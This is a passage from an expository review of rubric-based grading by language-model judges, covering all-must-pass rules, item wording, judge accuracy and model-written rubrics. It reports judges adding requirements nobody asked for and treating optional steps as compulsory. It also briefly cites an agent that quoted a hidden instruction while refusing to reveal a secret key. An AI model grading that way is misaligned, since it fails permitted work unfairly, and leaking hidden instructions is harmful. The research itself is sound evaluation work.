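Universities face the same choice of rules when they combine exam results. Medical students at Heidelberg had to pass two written examinations and a practical clinical examination (OSCE) separately. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015) found in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* that each of the three had a reliability above 0.75, but they estimated that two equivalent rounds of these examinations would agree on who passed overall with a kappa of only 0.47. The requirement to pass every component explains only part of this low agreement. Only seven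 of the 147 students failed any component, and kappa is often low when nearly everyone gets the same verdict. Kappa was also low for each component on its own.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) grades AI agents on everyday errands, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of the task's 5 to 13 items. In one task, the agent has to pick a restaurant for a dinner party from a folder of conflicting records. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed solely because they did not name the supporting files, so they got the same grade as an attempt that recommended a closed restaurant. The user had asked for the files to be named, so these weren't errors by the judge, but few people would consider the two failures equally serious.

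The choice of items can also affect rankings under this rule. Koc and colleagues ran the models through five harnesses, the programs that let a model read files and take actions. When they rescored the same work without the items about sources and outdated information, the Codex harness moved from fourth place to first. The top four had been within 0.2 percentage points of one another, so a small change in scores was enough to reorder them.

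The benchmark's judge also gave both a pass and a fail to six of 40 unchanged submissions when it graded them repeatedly. In a separate check of single items, human graders confirmed 186 of the judge's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. Under all-must-pass, one wrong fail is enough to reject a submission. The researchers selected the items partly by verdict, so these figures don't give the judge's overall error rate.

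Under this rule, failing any one item fails the whole response, even if it is one of the items judges agree on least. In the research reports that Rao and Callison-Burch studied, two judges agreed on 74.2% of verdicts about "nice-to-have" items and on about 81% of verdicts about more important ones. An equal-weight average has a milder version of this problem. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out that such an average counts a verdict the judge is unsure of as much as a confident one.

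Adjusting the weights may not help much, though. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the item verdicts fixed and compared different ways of weighting and grouping them. None was consistently better.

An all-must-pass rule lowers grades more on some tasks than on others. On *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for research agents, the share of individual tests passed was 21.7 to 35.9 percentage points higher than the share of tasks on which every test passed. Even on failed tasks, agents passed 52% to 66% of the tests on average, and the all-must-pass rule gives no credit for these.

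Requiring every item to be met isn't necessarily harsher than an overall judgement. On *iOSWorld* (2026), which tests agents that operate a phone, the share of tasks with every item met differed by only about 0.8 to 2.3 points from the pass rate given by a separate holistic verdict. The items there are steps towards the task's objective, so an agent that completes the task has probably met them all.

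### What the items require: the Recon experiments

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari and colleagues built a test bed called Recon to find out what makes a checklist strict. It contains 12 invented cloud-computing environments, each with an inventory of its settings and two planted security problems. An automated agent must report the problems, and the judge compares its report with the inventory. So that they would know which reports should pass, the researchers wrote two correct reports for each environment and four with one flaw each: a missing finding, an invented finding, a finding placed on the wrong resource, or an exaggerated consequence.

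In one environment, anyone on the internet can read a folder of payroll files, and the system keeps no log of who reads them. A correct report names both problems. The hand-written rubric has six items, including whether the report identifies the exposed folder and whether it avoids claiming exposures that don't exist. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a second rubric of twelve items from the inventory alone. Some of those items go beyond the task, such as one that requires the report to recommend closing the folder.

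Asgari and colleagues presented both sets of items to the judge in three ways. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, these shares of the correct reports passed:

| How the judge applied the items | Hand-written, 6 items | Generated, 12 items |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict on each, all must pass | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| One paragraph, one overall verdict | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Score from 1 to 5 on each, all must reach 4 | 95.8% | 8.3% |

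Every combination caught all the flawed reports. Two other Claude models gave similar results with the yes/no version. Across the three judges, 95.8% to 100% of correct reports passed the hand-written checklist, and 0% to 4.2% passed the generated one.

Adding items to a checklist does not make good answers fail if they meet the added items. Going from the first two hand-written items to four and then all six raised the share of flawed reports caught from 52.1% to 74.0% to 100%, while the share of correct reports passed stayed at 95.8%. The first four generated items passed only 20.8% of correct reports, so the number of items did not cause the low pass rate.

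The hand-written rubric had an advantage because its author wrote it with the planted problems in mind. When the researchers added one more real problem to each inventory, the rubric caught none of the 12 reports that omitted the new problem.

### False fails that repeat

Most of the false fails on Recon are consistent because they come from misplaced strictness rather than run-to-run noise. If an item requires a recommendation, a competent judge will fail a report without one every time.

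Random variation between runs is too small to explain the failure rates of over 90% under the generated rubrics. When Asgari and colleagues reran the same rubric, between 0% and 3.2% of the item answers changed. A 3.2% difference between two runs corresponds to random flips in about 1.6% of the answers in each run. With eight items, flips at that rate would fail about 12% of correct reports.

Another of their results seems to give only weak support to the worked example's assumption that errors are independent. Across 12 versions of the rubrics, multiplying the items' pass rates predicted, to within 2 percentage points, the share of correct reports that passed. But they multiplied the rates separately for each environment, which has only a few correct reports. In one version of the payroll rubric, three items each failed all three correct reports, so the product is zero and matches the result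 exactly, whether or not the errors are independent.

The aggregation rule still made a large difference. Under a separate generated rubric with four to ten items per environment, 2 of 36 correct reports (5.6%) passed when every item had to pass. Allowing one "no" raised this to 25 (69.4%), so about two-thirds of the reports that had failed were one item short. A model revised the wording over three rounds, but the pass rate under the stricter rule stayed at 5.6%.

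Allowing one "no" would be a bad idea with the hand-written rubric, because the relaxed rule treats essential and unnecessary items alike. In the payroll environment, three of the four original flawed reports each failed exactly one of the rubric's six items. The relaxed rule would pass the report that didn't mention the missing log, the one that invented an exposure and the one that described an imaginary attack.

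### Answers that people had labelled

The Recon reports are artificial, so Asgari and colleagues ran similar tests on two datasets with human labels. They took 160 answers and news summaries written by language models from RAGTruth, half of which annotators had judged faithful to the source text. They also took 146 summaries of conversations from SummEdits, half of which were consistent with the conversation. Opus wrote ten general items for each dataset in order of importance. Sonnet graded with the first three, the first six or all ten, and a text passed only if it met every item used. In the free-form condition, the judge gave one verdict without items.

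| | RAGTruth: good passed | RAGTruth: bad caught | SummEdits: good passed | SummEdits: bad caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 80.6% | 88.1% | 91.1% | 76.0% |
| 3 items | 77.5% | 92.5% | 86.3% | 77.4% |
| 6 items | 55.6% | 96.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| 10 items | 41.2% | 95.0% | 76.7% | 83.6% |

On RAGTruth, three items did about as well overall as the free-form verdict, catching more bad responses and passing slightly fewer good ones. Going from three items to ten lowered the share of faithful responses passed by 36 percentage points and raised the share of bad ones caught by at most 4 points. On SummEdits the change was smaller, and the loss and gain were closer to equal, probably because general items about accuracy rarely require anything that a consistent summary lacks.

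The most damaging RAGTruth item required the judge to reject conclusions that go beyond what the source directly supports. On this item, the judge failed 21 of 40 faithful answers to questions in one run and 22 in the other, so this problem too is mainly strictness. One question was why Oracle had two chief executives. A faithful answer said that the founder had stepped down and named the two people now in the role. The judge failed it on this item and on another about unsupported answers, although the answer's only inference was the point of the source passages.

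On RAGTruth, 75.0% of faithful responses passed when the same ten items appeared as one paragraph and the judge gave a single verdict, compared with 41.2% item by item and 80.6% in free form. On Recon, presenting the generated items as a paragraph had made no difference. The results probably differ because a Recon report either contains a recommendation or doesn't, whereas many RAGTruth failures concern a slight inference. A judge giving one verdict can decide that such an inference is too minor to matter, but under an all-must-pass rule, one failed item fails the whole response.

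### Pass marks on a scale

A 1-to-5 scale avoids splitting the answer into yes/no items, but a pass mark turns the scores back into yes/no verdicts. Asgari and colleagues had the three judges score the Recon reports for groundedness, completeness and how easily a reader could act on them. When a report needed a 5 to pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. The judges differed widely only in this condition.

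The pass mark amplifies small differences in how judges use the scale. Suppose two judges rank the reports in the same order, but one gives excellent work a 5 and the other gives it a 4. With a pass mark of 5, the first judge passes all the excellent reports and the second passes none.

Moving the pass mark also changes which errors get through. Sonnet passed 95.8% of the reports with a missing finding when the mark was 3, 58.3% when it was 4 and none when it was 5. But when the mark was 5, Sonnet also failed nearly half the correct reports.

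Pass rates can vary just as widely when the judge scores many components. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, gives each run a weighted average of component scores from 1 to 5. The share of runs that pass falls from 53.86% at a cutoff of 75% to 31.72% at 85% and 7.38% at 95%. The ranking of systems stays fairly stable except at the highest cutoff, so the choice of cutoff matters most for judging whether the work is good enough.

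### How accuracy can hide strictness

A rubric's accuracy depends on the mix of answers in the test set. If *f* is the share of flawed ones,

accuracy = (1 − f) × share of correct answers passed + f × share of flawed answers caught

People often build test sets by planting defects in answers, so *f* is high and the first term has little effect. The generated Recon rubric passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. In the same experiment, the hand-written rubric passed 97.2% of correct reports and caught 83.3% of flawed ones. On a test set that is 90% flawed, the generated rubric would have the higher accuracy, 89% against about 85%, even though it is nearly useless.

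Balanced accuracy, the plain average of the two shares, does not depend on *f*. It is 52% for the generated rubric, about what a coin toss would get, and 90% for the hand-written one. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing judges and show how it relates to the comparison of systems. The link is a quantity called Youden's J:

J = share of correct answers passed + share of flawed answers caught − 1

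measured difference between two systems = J × true difference

J is 0.042 for the generated rubric and about 0.8 for the hand-written one. If one system gets 20 percentage points more of its reports right than another, the measured difference would be less than one point with the generated rubric and about 16 points with the hand-written one. The formula assumes that the judge makes each kind of error equally often on both systems, which may not hold if the judge favours its own answers.

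Accuracy can also be misleading when flaws are rare. In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, 8.3% of the answers break a safety rule. One judge catches 76% of these and correctly clears 85% of the rest, while another catches 57% and clears 92%. The second judge has higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) but lower balanced accuracy (0.75 against 0.81). Balanced accuracy weights the two error rates equally, so it is a poor guide when one error matters much more than the other.

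### When a strict rule is worth its cost

Dropping the checklist carries a different risk, that judges will pass incomplete reports. With a free-form verdict on Recon, all three judges passed every correct report, but they also passed most of the reports with a missing finding (100% for Sonnet, 83.3% for Haiku and 75.0% for Opus). The free-form prompt covered correctness but not completeness, so a true but incomplete report could seem acceptable. Only the rubric included an instruction to look for what was missing.

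Some tasks also need a complete answer. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) tests whether models can answer professional questions about spreadsheets. Its rubrics average about 11 items, and an answer must pass all of them. One failed answer gave three of the eight codes the user had asked for. All three were genuine, but someone relying on the list would have missed the other five. Averaging the item verdicts would also be too generous, because about a third of the benchmark's items are prohibitions or conditions that an empty response would meet.

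Many designers therefore give a veto only to the most important items. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, an attempt must pass every "crux" and "critical" item, but it can fail minor ones and still succeed. If only two of the ten items in the worked example had a veto, the good answer would pass both about 90% of the time, compared with 60% when all ten had one. But important items can be hard to judge. On the core items for the top-ranked system in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, agreement between the two judges had a kappa of only 0.31.

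*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), another coding benchmark, uses a weighted sum but caps the score, for example at 0.60, if the work fails an essential item. Some preconditions, such as passing the project's existing tests, add no points, but points elsewhere can't make up for failing them. The benchmark keeps partial credit because a plain pass/fail rule would put four of the weaker models between 1% and 4%, too close together to compare.

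*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a similar rule to train models:

reward = g × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ)

Each *s* is an item's score from 0 to 1 and each *w* is its weight. The gate *g* is 0 if any essential item scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met, and 1 otherwise. A separate gate gives zero for faults such as endless repetition.

A fully strict rule can also work well in training. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compared three rewards for training models to follow instructions. An all-or-nothing reward led to a benchmark score of 58.1, a reward for the fraction of items met led to 53.6, and an equal mix of the two led to 55.7. The paper suggests that the all-or-nothing reward encouraged the model to meet every requirement rather than most of them. It also notes that instruction-following benchmarks tend to use all-or-nothing scoring, so the reward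 that did best was also the one most similar to how the models were tested.

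## How judges read the wording of a single item

To grade an answer on a single item, a judge must find the relevant part of the answer, interpret the item's terms, decide whether partly meeting the item is enough, and choose yes or no. Two judges can disagree on any of these decisions, even though a language model may not make them separately or in this order. The reason a model writes down also may not be what led to its verdict.

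### One answer and three items

The pupil in the earlier example wrote, "The cold glass makes water vapour in the air turn into liquid. This is condensation." Here are three badly written items for that answer:

- Vague: "The explanation is clear."
- Compound: "The answer names condensation and explains why it happens on a humid day."
- Over-specific: "The answer says that the glass cools the air below its dew point."

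For each item, judge A says yes and judge B says no.

| Decision | Vague | Compound | Over-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the passage | A reads each sentence separately; B looks for a link between them | A takes "water vapour in the air" as the part about humidity; B finds no such part | A starts from "the cold glass"; B looks for "dew point" and finds nothing |
| Interpreting the terms | "Clear" means easy to read to A and free of gaps to B | A counts any mention of vapour as explaining why; B wants a reason | A accepts the same idea in other words; B wants the threshold |
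| Partial satisfaction | A forgives the missing humidity; B doesn't | A thinks naming condensation is the main thing; B wants both parts | A thinks cooling is close enough; B doesn't |

Splitting the compound item in two would confine the disagreement to humidity. Examples of clear and unclear explanations would narrow the possible readings of the vague item. The over-specific item is harder to fix with more precise wording. If the teacher required the exact words "dew point", both judges would agree and fail the pupil every time, but the item would be too strict because the question never called for that term.

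### Finding the evidence

The relevant passage is much harder to find in a long answer than in a two-sentence one. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark that tests judges on long outputs. Each of its 2,458 cases has one output, one item and a human verdict. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The other 843 concern trajectories, the full records of what a coding agent wrote and did, which average 49,400 tokens.

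One item required all the information in a report to fall between 2019 and 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the report because the report stated that period as its scope, but the judge missed older evidence further on. In a simplified example based on another case, an agent correctly refused to show a secret key but quoted a hidden instruction while refusing. The item was about quoting hidden instructions, yet the judge passed the agent for its refusal.

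Peng and colleagues tested how checking several items in one call affects grading, using six models on a fifth of the benchmark. On research reports, the effects were mixed and mostly small. On coding trajectories, every model did worse with four or five items per call than with one, and GLM-5.1's balanced accuracy fell by 35.4 points with five.

The exact sizes of these losses are uncertain. Only 145 of the 843 coding items are unmet, so a fifth of the benchmark would contain about 29 unmet items, spread over four equally weighted categories. One changed verdict could move the overall score by nearly two points, but that is too little to explain losses this large and consistent.

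Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, found a similar drop in accuracy when judges checked whether models had followed instructions. When GPT-4.1 gave a reason before each verdict, its balanced accuracy was 82.2% with one item per call and 70.4% with the whole checklist in one call. However, the comparison favours separate calls because of how the researchers chose the items. They had four judges grade whole checklists in one call and kept only the items on which the judges disagreed, which excluded items that judges handle easily in a batch.

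Their comparison between judges doesn't have this problem. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and a Qwen model graded the same answers to CFBench, an existing set of instructions. When they graded whole checklists without giving reasons, the scores ranged from 55% to 80% depending on the judge. When they graded one item per call and gave a reason first, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%, a narrower spread from the same rubric text.

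### Interpreting the terms

A long rubric can still be vague. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a detailed rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. The rubric relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which different political traditions understand differently, so two judges could each read the terms consistently and still give different grades.

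Graders can also agree on the facts about an answer and still disagree about the grade. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar-exam essay in which three examiners and three language models all noticed the same missing citation. One examiner put the essay in a low band, the other two put it in a high band, and all three models put it in the middle. The marking regulation did not cover this gap, so all three placements were consistent with it. The study attributes the variance to the rubric rather than the raters.

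An extra sentence in the regulation could plausibly reduce disagreement here, which is a point in favour of detail, but it wouldn't necessarily make the grades right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that rewriting contested items raised judges' agreement with each other but not with humans.

Models can also take a rubric's wording more literally than people do. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, two of three human raters gave the top accuracy level to an answer that claimed an SD card needs no power supply. All five judges chose "Partially accurate", and the three language models among them named the false claim as the reason. The raters may have thought the mistake too small to matter, but the judges' grade fits the level's wording better. Someone who measured only agreement with the human raters would count the judges as wrong.

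RubricEval gives mixed support for the expectation that judges do best on concrete items and worst on matters of taste. GPT-4o was right on 61.3% of items about the order of things and 79.0% of items about style and tone, while gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was right on 94.7% and 87.0%, respectively. The expected pattern is clearer on research reports in RuVerBench, where GPT-5.4, for example, scored 95.1 on format and 86.4 on logic.

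### When an answer meets part of an item

Evaluations differ in how they grade an item that is only partly met. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) instructs its judge to fail the item. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), the judge can answer "partially meets", and its instructions include examples of near misses. In one, the rubric requires an engine displacement of 269 cubic inches, and "around 270" still counts as fully met because the rounding isn't misleading. One of the prompts compared in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) has the judge score each item from 0 to 10.

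The pupil's answer to the compound item could therefore get nothing, partial credit or perhaps five out of ten, depending on the scoring convention, even if the judge's opinion of it stayed the same. These conventions are usually in the judge's instructions rather than the rubric, so two evaluations with identical rubrics can produce different grades.

Judges don't always follow instructions, even explicit ones. Peng and colleagues examined the errors of several leading models and found two common kinds. In the first, the judge passes an answer that meets only part of the item. For example, one item required a table row to give a study's title, a statistical test and a measure of diversification, and Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead. In the second, the judge adds requirements of its own. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described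 a filter for copied code because the answer did not explicitly call the filter a necessary precaution.

How strict a model was depended on the task. On coding trajectories, GPT-5.4 tended to be strict and often treated optional steps as compulsory, while Claude Opus 4.7 was more permissive. On research reports, the reverse was true. Adding a constant to all of GPT-5.4's grades to offset its strictness on code would therefore make its grades for reports less accurate.

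Peng and colleagues also tried changing the judge's instructions. A strict version required each item to be met explicitly and completely, and a flexible version told the judge to accept equivalent wording. On coding trajectories, the strict version raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, but Kimi was the strongest of the six models on these tasks. It is safer to conclude that a prompt that improves one judge may harm another. These results come from the same small subset as the batching test, so the exact figures are again uncertain.

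### How often judges are right

The full benchmark gives a better idea of accuracy. These are balanced accuracies in percent, averaged over the categories of item, and guessing would give 50:

| Grader | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Human annotators (average) | 94.5 | 90.5 |

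The best models come close to the human annotators, even though the annotators had an advantage because the final labels came from their own verdicts. Two groups labelled every case, and the researchers then settled the disagreements. Gemini's average error of about 5% on reports is close to the rate assumed in the earlier ten-item example.

However, RuVerBench tests well-written items. Peng and colleagues removed items that were subjective, combined several conditions, or could not be checked from the material supplied. This excluded most vague and compound items, so the scores provide little evidence of how judges would handle them.

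In two smaller checks, judges also agreed with people slightly less often than people agreed with one another. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark from Brazilian university entrance exams, two people agreed on 94.5% of item verdicts, while the judge agreed with one of them on 89.5% and the other on 87.0%. Most of the judge's errors were lenient. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for undesirable behaviour by models, people agreed with one another on 88.9% of verdicts and the judge agreed with people on 86.7%.

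RubricEval's headline result is much worse, with GPT-4o reaching a balanced accuracy of 55.97% on the hard subset, barely better than guessing. The version tested dates from November 2024, and several newer models did much better on the same items. GPT-5.1 scored 72.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0% and o3 84.8%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also newer, scored only 55.7%, so age doesn't fully explain the differences.

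The hard subset is also unrepresentative by design. It contains items on which four judges disagreed twice, first in a batch and then one at a time. Two more models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, then set the labels, which gave o3 an advantage when it was tested. When people checked 160 labels from the whole benchmark, they agreed with 85.0% of them. At that rate, a judge that always agreed with people would score about 85%, roughly the same as o3. The subset is therefore useful for identifying poor judges but not for measuring how good the best ones are.

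### Repeating the question

A judge's errors on single items are often stable. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed across eight runs on 97.2% of items. Repetition helps with the rest, but only where the judge is right more often than wrong. If *p* is the chance that one call gives the correct verdict, the chance that a majority of three independent calls does is

P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

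For *p* = 0.9 this is 0.97, so voting helps. For *p* = 0.4 it is 0.35, so voting makes the result slightly worse.

Both effects appear in RuVerBench. On coding trajectories, taking the majority of five votes raised Kimi's score by 3.0 points and DeepSeek V4 Flash's by 4.3. On research reports, no model gained more than 1.2 points from any number of votes up to nine. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points on coding from three votes but lost 3.6 from nine. It was wrong in most of its nine runs on about a fifth of the items. A single call on those items was correct only 10.5% of the time, so adding votes made a wrong majority more likely.

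Adding a different judge could be more useful than running the same one again. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were similarly accurate, but on average their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding. Peng and colleagues take this to mean that errors depend more on the model than on how hard the item is. Some of the difference could also be random, since a model run twice wouldn't make exactly the same errors either.

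### Predicting a verdict without the answer

If judges respond to an item's wording as well as to the answer, the wording alone should help predict the verdict. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this on HealthBench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. Four models answered its medical questions, and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judged the answers against about 43,000 items. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the verdicts from the items' text, without the question or the answer. On items it had not seen in training, its balanced accuracy was 0.80 to 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers. Wording also predicted verdicts better than chance on ResearchRubrics, a non-medical benchmark.

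Items the judge failed were longer on average and more often contained words such as "not" and "fails". Bagaria and colleagues suggest that the wording may influence verdicts independently of the answer, but they caution that they found only an association.

The caution is important because some items are harder to meet, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the item. The physicians' verdicts on HealthBench were. A fairer test would train the same classifier on human verdicts for the same answers and check whether the model's verdicts were more predictable than the humans'.

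Bagaria and colleagues tried to rule out difficulty by reversing either the answer or the item. For 493 pairs, another model wrote one answer to meet the item and one to violate it. The judge was right about both answers in 37.7% of pairs, wrong about both in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. Random verdicts would produce 25%, 25% and 50%, so this judge was only modestly better than chance.

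The test that reversed the item is harder to interpret. The verdict changed as expected for 16.8% of answers from Gemma and 32.2% of those from Llama. In most other cases, the judge marked the item "not met" both times. Those verdicts could be correct, because an answer that never mentions antibiotics meets neither "recommends antibiotics" nor "advises against antibiotics".

The judge was also weak, with a balanced accuracy of 65.2% on RubricEval's easy subset, where the best models reached about 90%. Bagaria and colleagues say that limited model capacity does not explain their findings, but they tested no stronger judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found no consistent relation between an item's length and the accuracy of Jev's verdicts. If wording does push a judge towards "no", the result is likely to be wrongly strict verdicts rather than random errors.

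### Making items rigid on purpose

Deliberately changing an item's wording gives better evidence about cause. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 60 human-written rubrics for professional and command-line computer tasks. It describes nine faults, including subjective language (vague items), non-atomic criteria (compound items) and rigidity. A rigid item is stricter or narrower than the task requires, such as one that allows only a particular software library when several would work.

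To introduce the fault, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite half the items in each rubric. Its instructions were to keep the underlying requirement recognisable but demand one exact wording, format, order, length or method where the task allowed many. GPT-5.5 then played five experts suited to each task. For a review of emergency heart care, these included a cardiologist and a paramedic. Each simulated expert voted on whether each item was essential, and the votes gave a content validity ratio:

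ratio = (votes for "essential" − 2.5) / 2.5

The ratio is 1 if all five experts call the item essential and −1 if none do. The outcome measure is the average ratio across all items in a rubric.

Making half the items rigid lowered this average. The average fall was about twice the standard deviation of the changes across the 60 rubrics, which gives a Cohen's d of −2.04. When Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced GPT-5.5, d was −1.89, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-5.5 alone.

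In the original units, the average ratio fell by 0.87 for the professional tasks and 0.42 for the command-line tasks, or about 2.2 and 1.1 fewer votes per item. Only about half the items had changed, so the fall on the changed items was probably about twice as large.

These results don't show that rigidity raised variance or lowered scores, because nobody graded answers with the rigid rubrics. A lower ratio also doesn't mean that the simulated experts disagreed more, since they are as unanimous when an item gets no votes as when it gets all five. The direction of the result is unsurprising, because one model added requirements that the tasks did not need and others judged them inessential.

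The measures Aich and colleagues used are a poor guide to whether graders will disagree. Vague language barely affected these measures, and merging items into compound ones made the rubric's items look more relevant on average (d = +1.50). Aich and colleagues class vague and compound items as threats to reliability and rigid items as threats to validity. They based this classification on experts' critiques of 85 rubrics, not on measurements of how much grades varied.

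To measure the effect on variance, several judges would have to grade the same answers repeatedly with the original and rigid versions of each item. Rigid items could well lower the scores of good answers and still make judges agree more, because an exact heading or word count is easy to check.

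## Rubrics written and revised by language models

Good rubrics take experts a lot of time to write. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 items for HealthBench's 5,000 medical conversations. Many developers save this effort by having a language model draft the rubric and often revise it. Models then affect the grade both by writing the rubric and by applying it.

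### From a task to a draft

The simplest method is to give a model the task and some rules for the rubric, then ask for a list of items. Other methods in Chen and colleagues' survey give the model more material. It may compare preferred and rejected answers and turn the differences into items, work from a reference answer, or take standards from documents such as court judgments. Some systems draft the rubric only when they grade.

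A task description rarely lists everything a good answer needs, so a model writing a rubric has to fill in the rest. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) treat the rubric as a sample from the large set of requirements an expert would recognise, perhaps with a few that don't belong. Two drafts for the same task can therefore differ in which requirements they include, how many they include, or what standard they set for the same requirement.

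All of this happened when Claude Opus 5.5 wrote two rubrics for the payroll environment in Recon, the cloud-security test bed from *Rubrics Carry the Standard*. One prompt allowed four to ten items, and the other required exactly 12.

| | Draft with 8 items | Draft with 12 items |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The report notes that logging is off on two accounts | It also recommends turning logging on |
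| Exposed payroll files | The report recommends closing the folder | It also raises the question of whether anyone has already read the files |
| Layout | No requirement | Every finding has a severity and a remedy |

The hand-written rubric for this environment did not require remedies and mentioned logging on only one account, so a report could satisfy it and still fail both drafts.

Different drafting methods also produce rubrics of very different lengths, some longer than the rubrics experts write and some shorter. *Rubricon* reports average lengths for six methods. On ProfBench, a set of professional tasks, the averages range from 11.8 to 41.9 items, compared with 30.5 for the experts' rubrics. On HealthBench, they range from 7.9 to 24.1, compared with 14.7 for the experts'.

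### Judging again and drafting again

Gerek and colleagues measured how much a score changes when they repeat only the judging and when they also have a model rewrite the rubric. Their system grades patches (proposed changes to a program's code) without running them. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the code as it was before the patch and writes yes/no items weighted from 1 to 3. GPT-5.4 then judges each item, and the score is the weighted share of items met.

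They chose 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and four patches for each task. GPT-5.4 judged every patch five times under one fixed rubric. The agent also wrote three independent rubrics for each task, and GPT-5.4 scored the patches under all three.

| | Same rubric, judged again | New rubric each time |
|---|---|---|
| Average standard deviation of a score from 0 to 1 | 0.020 | 0.081 |
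| Agreement between rankings of the four patches (Kendall's tau) | 0.960 | 0.732 to 0.750 |

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Rewriting the rubric made the standard deviation about four times as large and the variance about 16 times as large. The standard deviation of 0.081 includes some judging noise, but removing it would lower the figure only to about 0.079, so nearly all of the variation comes from differences between rubrics. Grading a patch repeatedly under one rubric would not reveal this variation.

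The judge was quite consistent under a fixed rubric. Its verdict changed at least once in five runs for 4.8% of patch–item pairs, and 275 of the 400 patches got the same total every time. But in a larger set of 1,451 patches for the same tasks, a patch's scores under two different rubrics were about 0.11 apart on average, so a patch that scored 0.80 under one could easily score 0.69 or 0.91 under another.

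Overall, though, the three sets of rubrics were about equally good at separating successful patches from unsuccessful ones. On tasks with both kinds, Gerek and colleagues calculated the chance that a randomly chosen successful patch would outscore an unsuccessful one, and it was between 0.818 and 0.842 for each set. Rewriting the rubrics may therefore matter little when averaging over many tasks, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether to accept one patch.

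In practice, rubrics for one task could differ more than this, because all three drafts came from the same model with the same prompt and target length. Two separate teams would probably use different models, prompts and lengths. Length may matter least, since in an earlier comparison on 44 tasks, rubrics averaging 10.4, 12.3 and 22.8 items separated successful from unsuccessful patches almost equally well.

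Gerek and colleagues also graded the official solution to each of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The average score was 0.814, but only 59 solutions (11.8%) met every item, so a rule requiring every item to pass would have failed the other 441. Some of those solutions may have shortcomings, and the judge may have misread others. But scores were lowest on items about where to change the code, which suggests that some items required one particular approach.

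### Consistent within a model, different between models

In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) use GER-Eval, a framework for testing how models write and use rubrics. They had five models, all now fairly old, write grading criteria for conversation, summarisation and instruction-following tasks. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Each wrote five to eight criteria per dataset, such as coherence or informativeness, and then scored texts with its own criteria and with human ones. The researchers conclude that evaluation is consistent within each model but not between models.

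They tested each model's consistency by comparing its scores with and without worked examples in the prompt. They describe agreement as typically between 70% and 90% when models used their own criteria, but it fell below 70% in nine of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and was only 41% for GPT-4o-mini on biomedical summaries. Average agreement was 69% with the models' own criteria and 71% with human criteria, so models were not clearly more consistent when applying criteria they had written.

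Siro and colleagues report that different models agreed only to a limited extent when using generated criteria, although GPT-4o's criteria generalised better than Llama's. When the models saw only the task description for SummEval, a set of news summaries, 80% of GPT-4o's distinct criteria matched a human criterion, compared with 40% of GPT-4o-mini's. If one model both writes and applies the rubric, its consistent grades could therefore hide the fact that another model would have used a different standard.

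### How generated rubrics compare with human ones

Between-rubric variance does not show which rubric is better. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics by measuring how often judges chose the answer that people preferred in 1,147 pairs. Each judge was given no rubric, a rubric it had written itself, or one written by human annotators.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from human rubric |
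|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 points |
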